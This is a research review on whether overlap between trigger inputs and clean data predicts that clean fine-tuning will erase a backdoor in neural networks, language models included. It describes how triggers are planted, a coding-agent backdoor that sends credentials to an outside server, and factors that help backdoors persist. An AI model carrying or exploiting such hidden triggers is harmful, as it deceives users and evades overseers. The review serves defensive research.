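# Does overlap between trigger inputs and clean data predict whether a backdoor is forgotten?

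## Backdoors, forgetting and the overlap hypothesis

A backdoor is a behaviour that a neural network learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding altered examples to the training data or by releasing a model that already contains it. If somebody later trains the model on harmless data, the backdoor sometimes fades within a few thousand training steps and sometimes stays. One explanation, from research on continual learning (the study of networks that learn tasks one after another), is that later training disturbs a backdoor more when ordinary and triggered inputs share more of the network's internal features.

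For example, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a wrong guess in the question, and the model learns to ignore it. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model still answers Lima. In one in eight training examples, Khilar put a short phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to match the user's guess. After training, the model answers Quito if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:" and Lima otherwise.

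The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. Khilar measured it on 96 triggered prompts, and a working backdoor scored close to 100%. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 88%, so the model's owner would notice nothing.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning is further training of a backdoored model on data that contains no trigger. Backdoor forgetting is the fall in ASR that this training causes without targeting the trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the fall can be large. It studied coding agents in which a certain comment in a file sets off a command that sends the user's credentials to an outside server. After 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning, ASR had dropped from 100% to 8%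 in the model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in the one with 7 billion and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

Other backdoors hardly weaken with further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that enter a model during pretraining, its first and largest stage of training. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the more successful of two triggers had an ASR of 92.0% after clean supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. These figures are not comparable with the 7% to 20% above, because Hu and colleagues counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the behaviour, whereas Zhan and colleagues allowed one attempt per input. A backdoor that fires on a tenth of attempts at every prompt would score about 97% on the 32-attempt measure. The supervised stage also lacks a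 useful baseline, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test.

The new data must contain no trigger, which rules out some results that look relevant. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second, known backdoor into agents that already had one. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original never survived intact. This result is suggestive, but the new data taught the model a competing response to a closely related trigger, which interferes with the original backdoor far more directly than clean fine-tuning does.

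Researchers also install backdoors on purpose, to stand in for a goal that a model might hide during training and act on afterwards. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argued that if a standard safety technique removed the hidden behaviour from all such models, this would be evidence that the real failure is unlikely to arise. They did not expect that outcome, and Zhan and colleagues recount that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) did stay active through reinforcement learning for safety. If a backdoor's survival depends on something as incidental as how rare its trigger is, neither its removal nor its survival can easily be generalised to a hidden goal with a different kind of trigger.

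### Features, gradients and superposition

A feature is a pattern in the input that a model encodes: a curved edge in an image, or the fact that a sentence is in French. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Most of the work on overlap assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. In the notation of Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, the activation for an input x is then a weighted sum,

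a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … ,

where φᵢ is the vector for feature i and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that feature is present in x.

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 when they are opposite. If all the feature vectors in a layer are orthogonal, later layers can read any one feature without picking up the others. Two inputs can therefore overlap either because the same feature is active in both or because different features are active whose directions are not orthogonal.

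That second possibility is hard to avoid. A layer with n neurons has room for only n orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. Networks use these directions to encode more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so when one feature is active, later layers also receive a weak signal for its neighbours. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together.

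Large language models seem to do the same. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports strong superposition in them, and *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) adds evidence that features with related meanings lie at angles well below 90 degrees, though it tests a fairly small set of features. "Disjoint" features in a real model therefore still overlap somewhat, and a trigger with an ordinary meaning probably has closer neighbours than a nonsense string.

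The loss is a number that measures a model's errors during training. The gradient measures how steeply the loss would rise if each weight in the network were increased separately. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. If a weight reads a feature, its gradient is proportional to how active the feature was, so the step does not change the weight if the feature was inactive.

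### The hypothesis and its predictions

The idea that overlap causes forgetting predates this work on backdoors. Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of old learning when a network learns something new, and French (1991) called it "a direct consequence of the overlap of distributed representations" in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. In a tiny supporting experiment, a network with eight hidden units learned eleven associations and then one more, after which it needed an average of 330 training cycles to recover one of the old ones. When French made the network concentrate each pattern in two of the eight units, the average fell to 53 cycles. When each pattern was spread over four or more units, recovery took as long as it had originally, or longer.

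For a backdoor, the old learning is the link from trigger to behaviour, and the new learning comes from the clean data. The hypothesis is then that clean fine-tuning lowers ASR most where clean inputs activate the same features through which the trigger produces its behaviour. Three predictions follow.

1. **Disjoint features protect a backdoor.** If no clean input activates the trigger's features, the weights that read them receive no gradient, and the link to the behaviour stays as it was. Masip and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a simplified model with a single layer of features. They also note an exception: weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, can wear away a feature that the new data never use.
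2. **Trigger types differ in how fast the model forgets them.** A rare-token trigger is a word or string that almost never occurs in clean text, so it should last. A semantic trigger depends on meaning, such as a topic, an instruction or a stated year, and may be worded in many ways; clean text will touch on neighbouring meanings and should erode it sooner. A distributional trigger is a property of the whole input, such as its style, its syntax or the period its content comes from. Since clean text also has a style and a syntax, this type looks the most exposed.
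3. **Overlap measured before fine-tuning forecasts ASR after it.** This is the most demanding of the three, because it leaves no room for picking a measure once the outcome is known. A fair test must also compare backdoors that the model learned equally well. Otherwise a feeble backdoor with little overlap might vanish before a robust one with a lot.

A difficulty with the hypothesis in this form is that shared features need not cause forgetting. In the simplified model of Masip and colleagues, a feature that both tasks use in the same way survives. Forgetting is worst when both tasks use a feature but it counts towards opposite answers. Continual-learning experiments have likewise found more forgetting at intermediate similarity than at the highest. A measure of overlap that ignores how each task uses the shared features may therefore miss what determines whether a backdoor is forgotten,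 so it matters a great deal which measure a study used.

### Three kinds of overlap

**Support overlap** is how often the trigger, or something the model treats like it, occurs in the clean data. Hu and colleagues tested one trigger that ordinary text does not contain, a run of ten half-width East Asian full stops, and one that could turn up in normal work, any file path that includes the word "anthropic". The definition includes inputs the model treats like the trigger because the path trigger also worked on paths that were absent from the poisoned data, so counting only exact matches would underestimate the overlap.

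Their results appear to go against the hypothesis, though they reflect how well each backdoor took hold more than how fast the model forgot it. After all the clean training, the rare string had an ASR of 10.5% and the ordinary paths 92.7%. But the rare string had reached only 13.1% by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so most of the gap existed before the later stages began. The two tests also presented their triggers differently. The statistical analysis in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) likewise concerns whether a backdoor works in the first place, rather than whether it is forgotten. In that analysis, an attack succeeds more easily if the trigger moves inputs to regions where clean data are scarce, which amounts to low support overlap.

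**Activation overlap** is the similarity between the internal activations for triggered and clean inputs. French's version takes the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averages over the units. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Cosine similarity between the two activation vectors can also measure overlap.

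**Gradient overlap** compares what the two kinds of data would do to the weights. Let the backdoor loss measure how far the model is from producing the backdoor behaviour on triggered inputs, so that a *lower* loss means a stronger backdoor. Write G_bd for its gradient, G_cl for the gradient of the loss on clean data and η for the size of a training step. Zhan and colleagues show that, after one small clean step,

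new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_bd · G_cl).

Gradient overlap is the inner product in brackets, or the corresponding cosine. Unlike support overlap, it can be negative. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the gradient overlap is positive and weakens it when the overlap is negative. The approximation covers a single step, and the gradients can change direction as training continues.

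The Peru question shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the owner of Khilar's model fine-tunes it on more questions about capitals, in which users suggest wrong answers and the model corrects them. "Quartz ledger:" never appears, so support overlap is essentially zero. Activation overlap is likely to be high, since the triggered and clean prompts can match word for word apart from the opening phrase. Gradient overlap is probably negative, because the clean examples train the model to contradict the user on prompts almost identical to those where the backdoor makes it agree. If the users in the new data always guessed right instead, the correct reply would always agree with them. Support overlap would still be essentially zero and activation overlap would likely still be high, but gradient overlap could well turn positive. These signs are guesses from the set-up, and nobody has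 measured them here, but they show why "high overlap" on its own predicts very little.

### The part that the trigger adds

High activation overlap is also easy to obtain, because a triggered input is usually a clean input plus a small addition. The two share most of their features whether or not the model will later forget the backdoor. Forgetting should depend on whether clean data ever activate the features that the trigger adds, and on how clean training changes the connection between those features and the output.

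*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes one way to isolate what a trigger adds to a model's activations. Each input is run through the model with and without the trigger, one set of activations is subtracted from the other at a chosen layer, and the differences are averaged over many inputs. This cancels out what the two versions have in common and leaves a direction that can be compared with others by cosine similarity.

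A small change to the input can become a large one inside the network. *InstantForget* (2026) measured this in image classifiers with four kinds of trigger, from a small patch to patterns spread over the whole image. At the last block, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between activations with and without the trigger ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The patch affected a small area of the feature map in the early layers and the whole map by the last block. These measurements come from a single training run, but they are enough to show that activation overlap depends heavily on the layer measured.

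In language models, a short trigger may have less effect on the model's activations. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. With short triggers, the activations in the middle layers still mostly reflected the harmful request, and retraining on safety data overwrote the backdoor. The overlap hypothesis would predict this, since safety data are full of harmful requests paired with refusals. However, the survey offers the similarity in activations as an explanation for the forgetting, not as a measured relation between overlap and ASR.

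The mechanism linking a trigger to its output can overlap with normal processing even when the trigger itself does not. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines triggers that make a model switch to another language. The attention heads (components that pass information between positions in a text) that responded to the trigger partly coincided with those that handle the language in ordinary use. Heads common to both sets made up between 18% and 43% of all the heads in either. Such a backdoor therefore relies partly on heads that clean text in the same language also uses. Whether training on that text weakens or preserves the backdoor depends on the sign of the gradient overlap.

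## Task similarity and forgetting in continual learning

French's early result suggested that more overlap means more forgetting. Later experiments varied the similarity of two successive tasks across its whole range, and in most of them forgetting rose with similarity up to a point and then fell.

### Image classifiers trained on two tasks in turn

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In their basic design, a network learns to distinguish five of the classes and then trains only on the other five. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy on the first five. Each task has its own output layer, or head, but the tasks share all the layers below. Most of the forgetting came from changes in the shared layers closest to the output. Resetting those layers to their values from before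 the second task restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of early layers restored far less.

Their first experiments gave contradictory answers about whether similarity between tasks reduces or increases forgetting. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task used another pair of objects than when it used a pair of animals. But when the network had first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, training it on a new pair of objects reduced its accuracy on the old object classes more than on the animal classes.

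Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network learned from the first task. A network trained only on objects has not learned to encode animals differently, so its features for both possible second tasks are fairly similar to those for the first, though less so for animals. A network trained to separate animals from objects encodes them far enough apart that further training on one kind causes little forgetting of the other. Task similarity therefore depends on the trained network as well as on the images.

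To vary similarity smoothly, they blended the two datasets. Each image in the second task was a weighted average of a new image and an old one,

x = λ·x_new + (1 − λ)·x_old,

with the labels blended in the same proportion. At λ = 0 the second task repeats the first, and at λ = 1 it is entirely new. The first task also included an "other" category of assorted images, which pushed the network to encode animals and objects differently. Forgetting was worst at intermediate values of λ. The design has a weakness, in that a low λ also keeps the old images and labels in the training data, so part of the protection at that end is probably plain rehearsal.

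### Why forgetting peaks in the middle

A simplified network explains the shape. Suppose that the features stay fixed after the first task and the second task changes only the final layer. Ramasesh and colleagues show that one pass of training then changes the output for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′)·e(x′),

where the sum runs over the new training inputs x′ and η is the step size. Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the feature activations for the two inputs, and e(x′) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, roughly the error that the network still makes on x′.

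Training on new data changes a network's output on old inputs only if their features overlap *and* the network makes errors on the new data. If a model has learned to name capital cities, training it on chess openings does little damage because the features barely overlap. More training on the same capitals also does little, because the model makes hardly any errors on them. Questions about each country's largest city would do more damage. The wording and the countries are almost the same, so the features overlap, but the answer for Brazil is now São Paulo instead of Brasília. Such a conflict over shared features is also the worst case in the model of Masip and colleagues.

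Forgetting increases with overlap on the rising side of this curve. On the falling side, greater overlap comes with greater agreement about the outputs, which reduces forgetting more than the added overlap increases it.

### Separating features from readouts

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) uses synthetic tasks, which, unlike photographs, let an experimenter change the features a task needs while holding the required outputs fixed. Each task is defined by a "teacher", a fixed random network whose output is the correct answer for any input. A "student" network trains on one teacher's answers and then on a second teacher's. Because the experimenter sets the teachers' weights, they know exactly how similar the teachers are.

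In the simplest version, each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks. Similarity was the cosine between the teachers' input weights. Forgetting was small when the cosine was 0 or 1 and largest in between. When the input weights were identical, the student forgot quickly just after switching to the second task and then mostly recovered, so measuring early would have given a rather different curve of forgetting against similarity.

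They then simulated wider networks and separately varied feature similarity (in the weights from input to hidden units) and readout similarity (in the weights from hidden units to output). For example, sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into low and high can use the same features with different readouts, while counting blue squares and counting red circles needs different features but can use the same readout. With either similarity held fixed, forgetting typically peaked at an intermediate level of the other. Forgetting was lowest in the long run when features and readouts were both identical, but the worst forgetting at any point during training was mildest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical.

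A follow-up by Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traces the peak in forgetting to changes in individual hidden units. After the first task, one student unit has specialised and the other is nearly idle. If the second teacher is unrelated to the first, training mostly uses the idle unit. If the teachers match, the specialised unit already fits the second task. At intermediate similarity, training moves the specialised unit partway towards the new task and uses the idle unit to fit the rest. This damages the solution to the first task, even though the student had enough units to learn both.

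Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, obtained an exact formula for a linear student. Each task generates its inputs and its correct outputs from a small set of hidden variables. Feature similarity, ρₐ, is the correlation between the two tasks' maps from hidden variables to inputs, and readout similarity, ρ_b, is the correlation between their maps to outputs. Subtracting Hiratani's retention score from 1 gives

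forgetting = ρₐ²(ρₐ² − 2ρₐρ_b + 1).

A value of 0 means that the old task is intact. At 1 the student does no better on it than an untrained network, and at 2 it makes twice the error of an untrained one. Some values computed from the formula:

| Feature similarity ρₐ | Unrelated readouts (ρ_b = 0) | Partly shared readouts (ρ_b = 0.5) | Identical readouts (ρ_b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
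| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The hump appears only in the last column, and it is small. Differentiating the formula shows that forgetting rises with feature similarity over the whole range if ρ_b is below about 0.94. Hiratani found the same asymmetry in a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. Shuffling the input pixels between tasks largely preserved performance on the first task, but changing the map from hidden variables to outputs pushed it below chance.

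Lee, Goldt and Saxe, by contrast, saw the hump at most levels of readout similarity. The results may differ because their student had a separate head for each task, so the second task could not overwrite the first one's output weights. Hiratani's student uses one set of output weights for both tasks. That setup is closer to a backdoored model, which also produces its normal and hidden behaviour through the same output layer.

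The effect of similarity on forgetting also depends on spare capacity. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, analysed linear regression in which the second task rotates a fraction α of the input dimensions and keeps the labels. With far more parameters than the task needs, worst-case forgetting is α²(1 − α)², which rises and then falls as α grows, like the last column of the table. With barely enough parameters it is 2α, so the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting. Their experiments with neural networks, which shuffled a central square of pixels in 28-by-28 digit images, gave broadly the same results. A network 400 units wide forgot most when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across. In a network 20 units wide, the forgetting curve was much flatter at the dissimilar end. Graham (2023), in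 *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found no statistically significant independent effect of similarity in a simple agent that learned routes through graphs.

### Predicting what a language model forgets

If overlap also governs forgetting in language models, we should be able to predict which facts or skills a round of fine-tuning will damage. The evidence on this is mixed.

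The best evidence that gradient similarity predicts forgetting comes from Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They divided exam questions into those a model answered correctly and those it got wrong, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and recorded which correct answers it lost. For each correctly answered question, they took the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the training questions. Among questions with a negative inner product, they compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 48.9% of the most negative third and 1.4% of the third closest to zero. The 3-billion version lost 37.9% and 0%. The gap was much smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model tested on medical questions, which lost 12.6% and 11.1%.

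An inner product also grows with the length of the gradients, and questions that the model answers with low confidence tend to have long gradients. Some of the effect may therefore arise because the model forgets low-confidence answers more easily. This explanation fits less well with another experiment in the same paper. When Yang and colleagues froze every parameter whose old and new gradients had opposite signs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned just as many new MMLU questions and forgot none of the old ones, compared with 21.4% under ordinary training. However, the method had access to the old questions it was meant to protect.

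Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, found almost no correlation between how similar a fine-tuning task is to a pretraining document and how much the model forgets that document. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model whose pretraining data are public, separately on 85 tasks and measured how much worse it became at predicting each of about 140,000 pretraining documents. Forgetting had a correlation of −0.05 with shared vocabulary, 0.02 with similarity of representations and 0.06 with the inner product of gradients.

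Forgetting was still predictable, but not from similarity. Multiplying a fixed vulnerability for each document by an overall strength for each task explained more than half of the variance, which means that much the same documents were forgotten whatever the model was learning. Their earlier paper, *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), made a yes-or-no prediction for each pair of new and old examples. On this kind of prediction, the later paper's best method scored 58.2 on F1 (a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect) for a 7-billion-parameter chat model, against 6.4 for random guessing. The simpler method of adding a task effect to an example effect scored 55.8.

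The two papers differ enough in design that both could be right. Yang and colleagues trained and tested on questions from the same exam, where features overlap heavily and answers can conflict, and they compared the extremes. Jin and Ren computed correlations across all pairs of tasks and documents, most of them unrelated, where gradient overlap may be too small to distinguish from noise. Jin and Ren's result is still a warning for backdoors, because how firmly a model learned something may matter more than how much it overlaps with the new data.

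Even an accurate gradient measurement may not predict the outcome of a long training run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, taught models a set of facts and tracked each fact's margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A linear model built from small test perturbations predicted changes in these margins with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but all five of their preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any for which they had validated the linear model. The approximation did support reliable guarantees for facts whose sensitivity to training changed little relative to their margin. These results also depended on plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language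 models, responses stopped being linear after about ten steps, and clean fine-tuning often runs for thousands.

Whether a backdoor counts as forgotten can also depend on whether we measure the model's outputs or its internal representations. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these. In the main experiment, which kept half the expansions, the models' use of the missing ones fell from about half to nearly zero. Internally, the models still treated the missing and retained expansions as equivalent, and stopped doing so only after orders of magnitude more training. In the accompanying theory, the first update depends on the difference between the old and new output probabilities,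 with the features held fixed.

Suppressing the behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and erasing the representation took time proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate tenfold would therefore make suppression take about ten times as long and erasure about a hundred times as long. A model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap between suppression and erasure. If backdoors behave the same way, the features that detect the trigger could survive long after the model's output changes and ASR falls.

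### Where a backdoor would lie on the curve

None of these experiments contained a trigger, so applying them to a backdoor requires deciding what the two tasks are. The natural choice is to treat the triggered behaviour as the old task and the clean data as the new one, but this predicts that almost every backdoor should be fragile, which is hard to reconcile with those that survive further training. In Khilar's model, for example, questions with and without "Quartz ledger:" share most of their features but require different answers. This is high feature similarity with low readout similarity, the worst case in Hiratani's table. With ρₐ = 0.95 and ρ_b = 0, the formula gives forgetting of 1.7, so clean fine-tuning on such questions should destroy the backdoor. Almost every backdoor has this structure, so the same prediction applies.

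Part of the problem is the order of learning. In these experiments, the network starts the second task only after finishing the first, so its errors on the second task are large at first. A backdoored model has usually been trained on poisoned and clean examples mixed together, so it already handles the clean ones. In the frozen-feature equation, e(x′) is then small and the output barely changes, however large the overlap. Fine-tuning on more of the same clean data would resemble repeating an old task, at the far right of the curve, but fine-tuning on an unfamiliar domain would not. Some research on image classifiers treats backdoor learning as two-stage continual learning, but training on a mixed dataset has no such stages.

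Learning the triggered and clean examples together also changes the features. To answer Quito with the phrase and Lima without it, the network must encode the phrase distinctly enough to switch the output. This resembles the four-class experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues, where a network that had to separate animals from objects forgot less about each when it was later trained on the other. Learning the examples together should therefore make the backdoor and the clean task less similar, but we can't tell from those results by how much.

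*Maslow's Hammer* also reports that interleaving two tasks during training works very well when they are unrelated or nearly identical, but can do worse than other remedies for forgetting when they are moderately similar, an effect it calls "catastrophic slowing". A backdoor trained alongside a moderately similar clean task might therefore be weaker even before clean fine-tuning begins.

The backdoor and the clean task require different outputs only when the trigger is present, so clean data can affect the backdoor only through features the two share. Measuring similarity over the whole input places the backdoor near the high-similarity end of the curve, but measuring only what the trigger adds places a nonsense phrase near the low-similarity end and a trigger with an ordinary meaning closer to the middle.

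The same backdoor can thus be placed at several points on the scale of task similarity, and its survival does not show which placement is correct, because forgetting is low at both ends of the scale. A backdoor might persist because clean data share none of the trigger's features, or because the model already fits the clean data so well that training on them changes it very little. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how much the trigger's own features overlap with clean data while holding constant the backdoor's initial strength and the model's error on the clean data.

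## Theory: how a clean update changes the response to a trigger

Some algebra shows that overlap and remaining clean error, the two explanations for a backdoor's survival, are factors in the same product. The sign of that product determines whether clean training weakens or strengthens the backdoor.

### A single clean step

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights. One step of clean fine-tuning moves them to θ − ηG_cl. For a small move, any smooth function of the weights changes by roughly its gradient times the move, so the backdoor loss changes by G_bd · (−ηG_cl). This is the first-order result that Zhan and colleagues use. Keeping one more term of the expansion gives

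change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (G_bd · G_cl) + ½η² G_clᵀ H G_cl,

where the matrix H contains the second derivatives of the backdoor loss and describes how sharply it curves.

The second term is usually negligible if η is small, but it matters when the model has learned the backdoor almost perfectly. The backdoor loss is then close to its minimum, so G_bd is nearly zero and the first term almost vanishes, whatever the clean data contain. Because the loss curves upwards around a minimum, the second term slightly increases the backdoor loss.

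*BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, uses the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients to bound the backdoor loss after one update on clean data. If the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough, the update does not reduce ASR. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, argue that when the gradients are aligned, training that lowers the clean loss does not raise the backdoor loss. This holds over a whole fine-tuning run only if the gradients stay aligned.

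In one common case the sign is known in advance. Suppose an attacker trains a model to convergence on a mixture in which a fraction p of the examples contain the trigger. Ignoring weight decay, the gradient of the combined loss is then zero:

(1 − p) G_cl + p G_bd = 0.

The two gradients therefore point in exactly opposite directions, unless both are zero. With one triggered example in eight, as in Khilar, G_cl would be −1/7 of G_bd. Poisoned training stopped where the weighted gradients of the two losses cancelled, so more training on the clean part of the same data can only weaken the backdoor at first. The effect may be tiny, since both gradients can be close to zero at that point. New clean data were not part of the poisoned training, so training on them can initially weaken or strengthen the backdoor.

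### Why activation overlap is not enough

Consider one linear layer, which multiplies a vector of incoming activations a by a matrix of weights. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, works backwards from the loss and gives each layer an error signal δ, which measures how much the loss would rise if each of the layer's outputs rose slightly. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is δᵢaⱼ. Multiplying the triggered and clean versions of this and adding up over all the weights gives

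G_bd · G_cl = (a_bd · a_cl) × (δ_bd · δ_cl).

The first factor is activation overlap, measured as a dot product rather than a cosine. The second is the similarity of the error signals. In many networks activations cannot be negative, so the second factor alone determines the sign of the product.

In the last layer of a model like Khilar's, the error signal is the predicted probabilities minus the target. As a made-up example, suppose that with "Quartz ledger:" the model gives Quito a probability of 95% and Lima 5%. The backdoor's target is Quito, so the error over (Lima, Quito) is (0.05, −0.05). Without the phrase, the model gives Lima 80% and the target is Lima, so the error is (−0.2, 0.2). The inner product of the two errors is −0.02, and a clean step weakens the backdoor. If the model already gave Lima 99% on the clean prompt, the inner product would be −0.001, and the step would have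 an effect 20 times smaller even if the activations were identical.

In a network with many layers, the gradient overlap is the sum of the products from each layer. In a language model, the sum also runs over pairs of positions in the two texts. The terms can differ in sign. Suppose the clean users always guess right, so that a clean prompt suggests Lima and the answer is Lima. Training the last layer on this example still favours Lima over Quito, which weakens the backdoor. But if an earlier layer controls how far the model copies the user's guess, the clean and backdoor examples both push that layer towards more copying, which strengthens the backdoor. The net change depends on which effect is larger, so a measurement at a single layer could get the sign wrong.

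A layer's contribution can be nonzero even when the activations are orthogonal, because many layers add a trainable constant, called a bias, to each output. A bias acts like a feature that is equally active on every input, so it contributes δ_bd · δ_cl however different the two inputs are. Biases are a small exception to the prediction that disjoint features protect a backdoor, and many large language models leave most of them out.

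### A worked example with two inputs

A linear model is the simplest one that shows all of this. It gives an input x the score w · x, where w is its vector of weights, and produces the backdoor response if the score is positive. Let c be a clean input and b a triggered input, both vectors of length 1, with cosine similarity s. Let r be the clean residual, which is the target score for c minus its current score.

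Fitting the clean point adds r·c to the weights, which raises the clean score by r because c has length 1. The triggered score changes by r(b · c) = r·s. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches the same weights, whether it takes one step or many, because every step moves w along c and training stops when the residual is zero.

Suppose the triggered score starts at 0.3, so the backdoor is on.

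| Clean residual r | Overlap s | Shift r·s | Triggered score afterwards | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.40 | 0.70 | Stronger |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.05 | 0.35 | Almost unchanged |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | −0.10 | Off |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.30 | Unchanged |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.10 | Off |

The three rows of the table with an overlap of 0.8 have different outcomes. The backdoor gets stronger if the model's score on the clean data is too low, disappears if it is too high, and doesn't change if the model already fits the data. Low overlap predicts the outcome more reliably, because at s = 0.1 the shift is small for any moderate residual. The last row is probably the most typical for a backdoor that contradicts the clean task, because clean training then pushes the score away from the backdoor response.

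In this example, it also matters which part of the triggered input we compare with c. Let the triggered input be c + t, no longer scaled to length 1, where t is what the trigger adds. Fitting c changes the clean score by r and the triggered score by r + r(t · c). The trigger's contribution is the difference between the two scores, so it changes by only r(t · c). If t is orthogonal to c, fitting c does not change this contribution.

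The backdoor can stop working even if the trigger's effect on the score doesn't change. Suppose the clean score is −0.5 and the trigger adds 0.8, so the triggered score is 0.3. If clean training lowers the clean score to −1, the triggered score falls to −0.2. Measured by ASR, the model has forgotten the backdoor, although the trigger still adds 0.8. If a defender then trained the model on something that raised the clean score again, the backdoor would return without the model being shown a trigger.

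### The neural tangent kernel

Neural networks are not linear in their weights, but for small changes they nearly are. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output for input x, taken at the starting weights θ₀. Then

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + φ(x) · (θ − θ₀).

This is the linear model with φ(x) in place of the input. The inner product K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which replaces s. The frozen-feature equation of Ramasesh and colleagues is the special case in which only the last layer trains. In general, the kernel covers every layer, so it depends on the backward pass as well as the activations. It doesn't include the errors, so it can't determine the direction of the change alone.

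Ren's thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, in a model that outputs probabilities, one step on a training example changes the log-probabilities for another input by about −η·A·K·G. G is the predicted probabilities minus the target on the training example, K is the kernel between the two inputs, and A is a correction that keeps the probabilities summing to one. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a step on a picture of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9 and had almost no effect for a picture of a 0. The size of the kernel changed a good deal during training, but the ranking of how strongly digits affected one another stayed fairly stable. G changed much more, shrinking quickly once the model classified an example well.

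Three papers prove or rely on some form of kernel stability during fine-tuning. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from a pretrained transformer, if the network is wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the kernel as constant and uses it to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) relies on a weaker claim, which it credits to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), that the relative influence of one input on others stays roughly stable.

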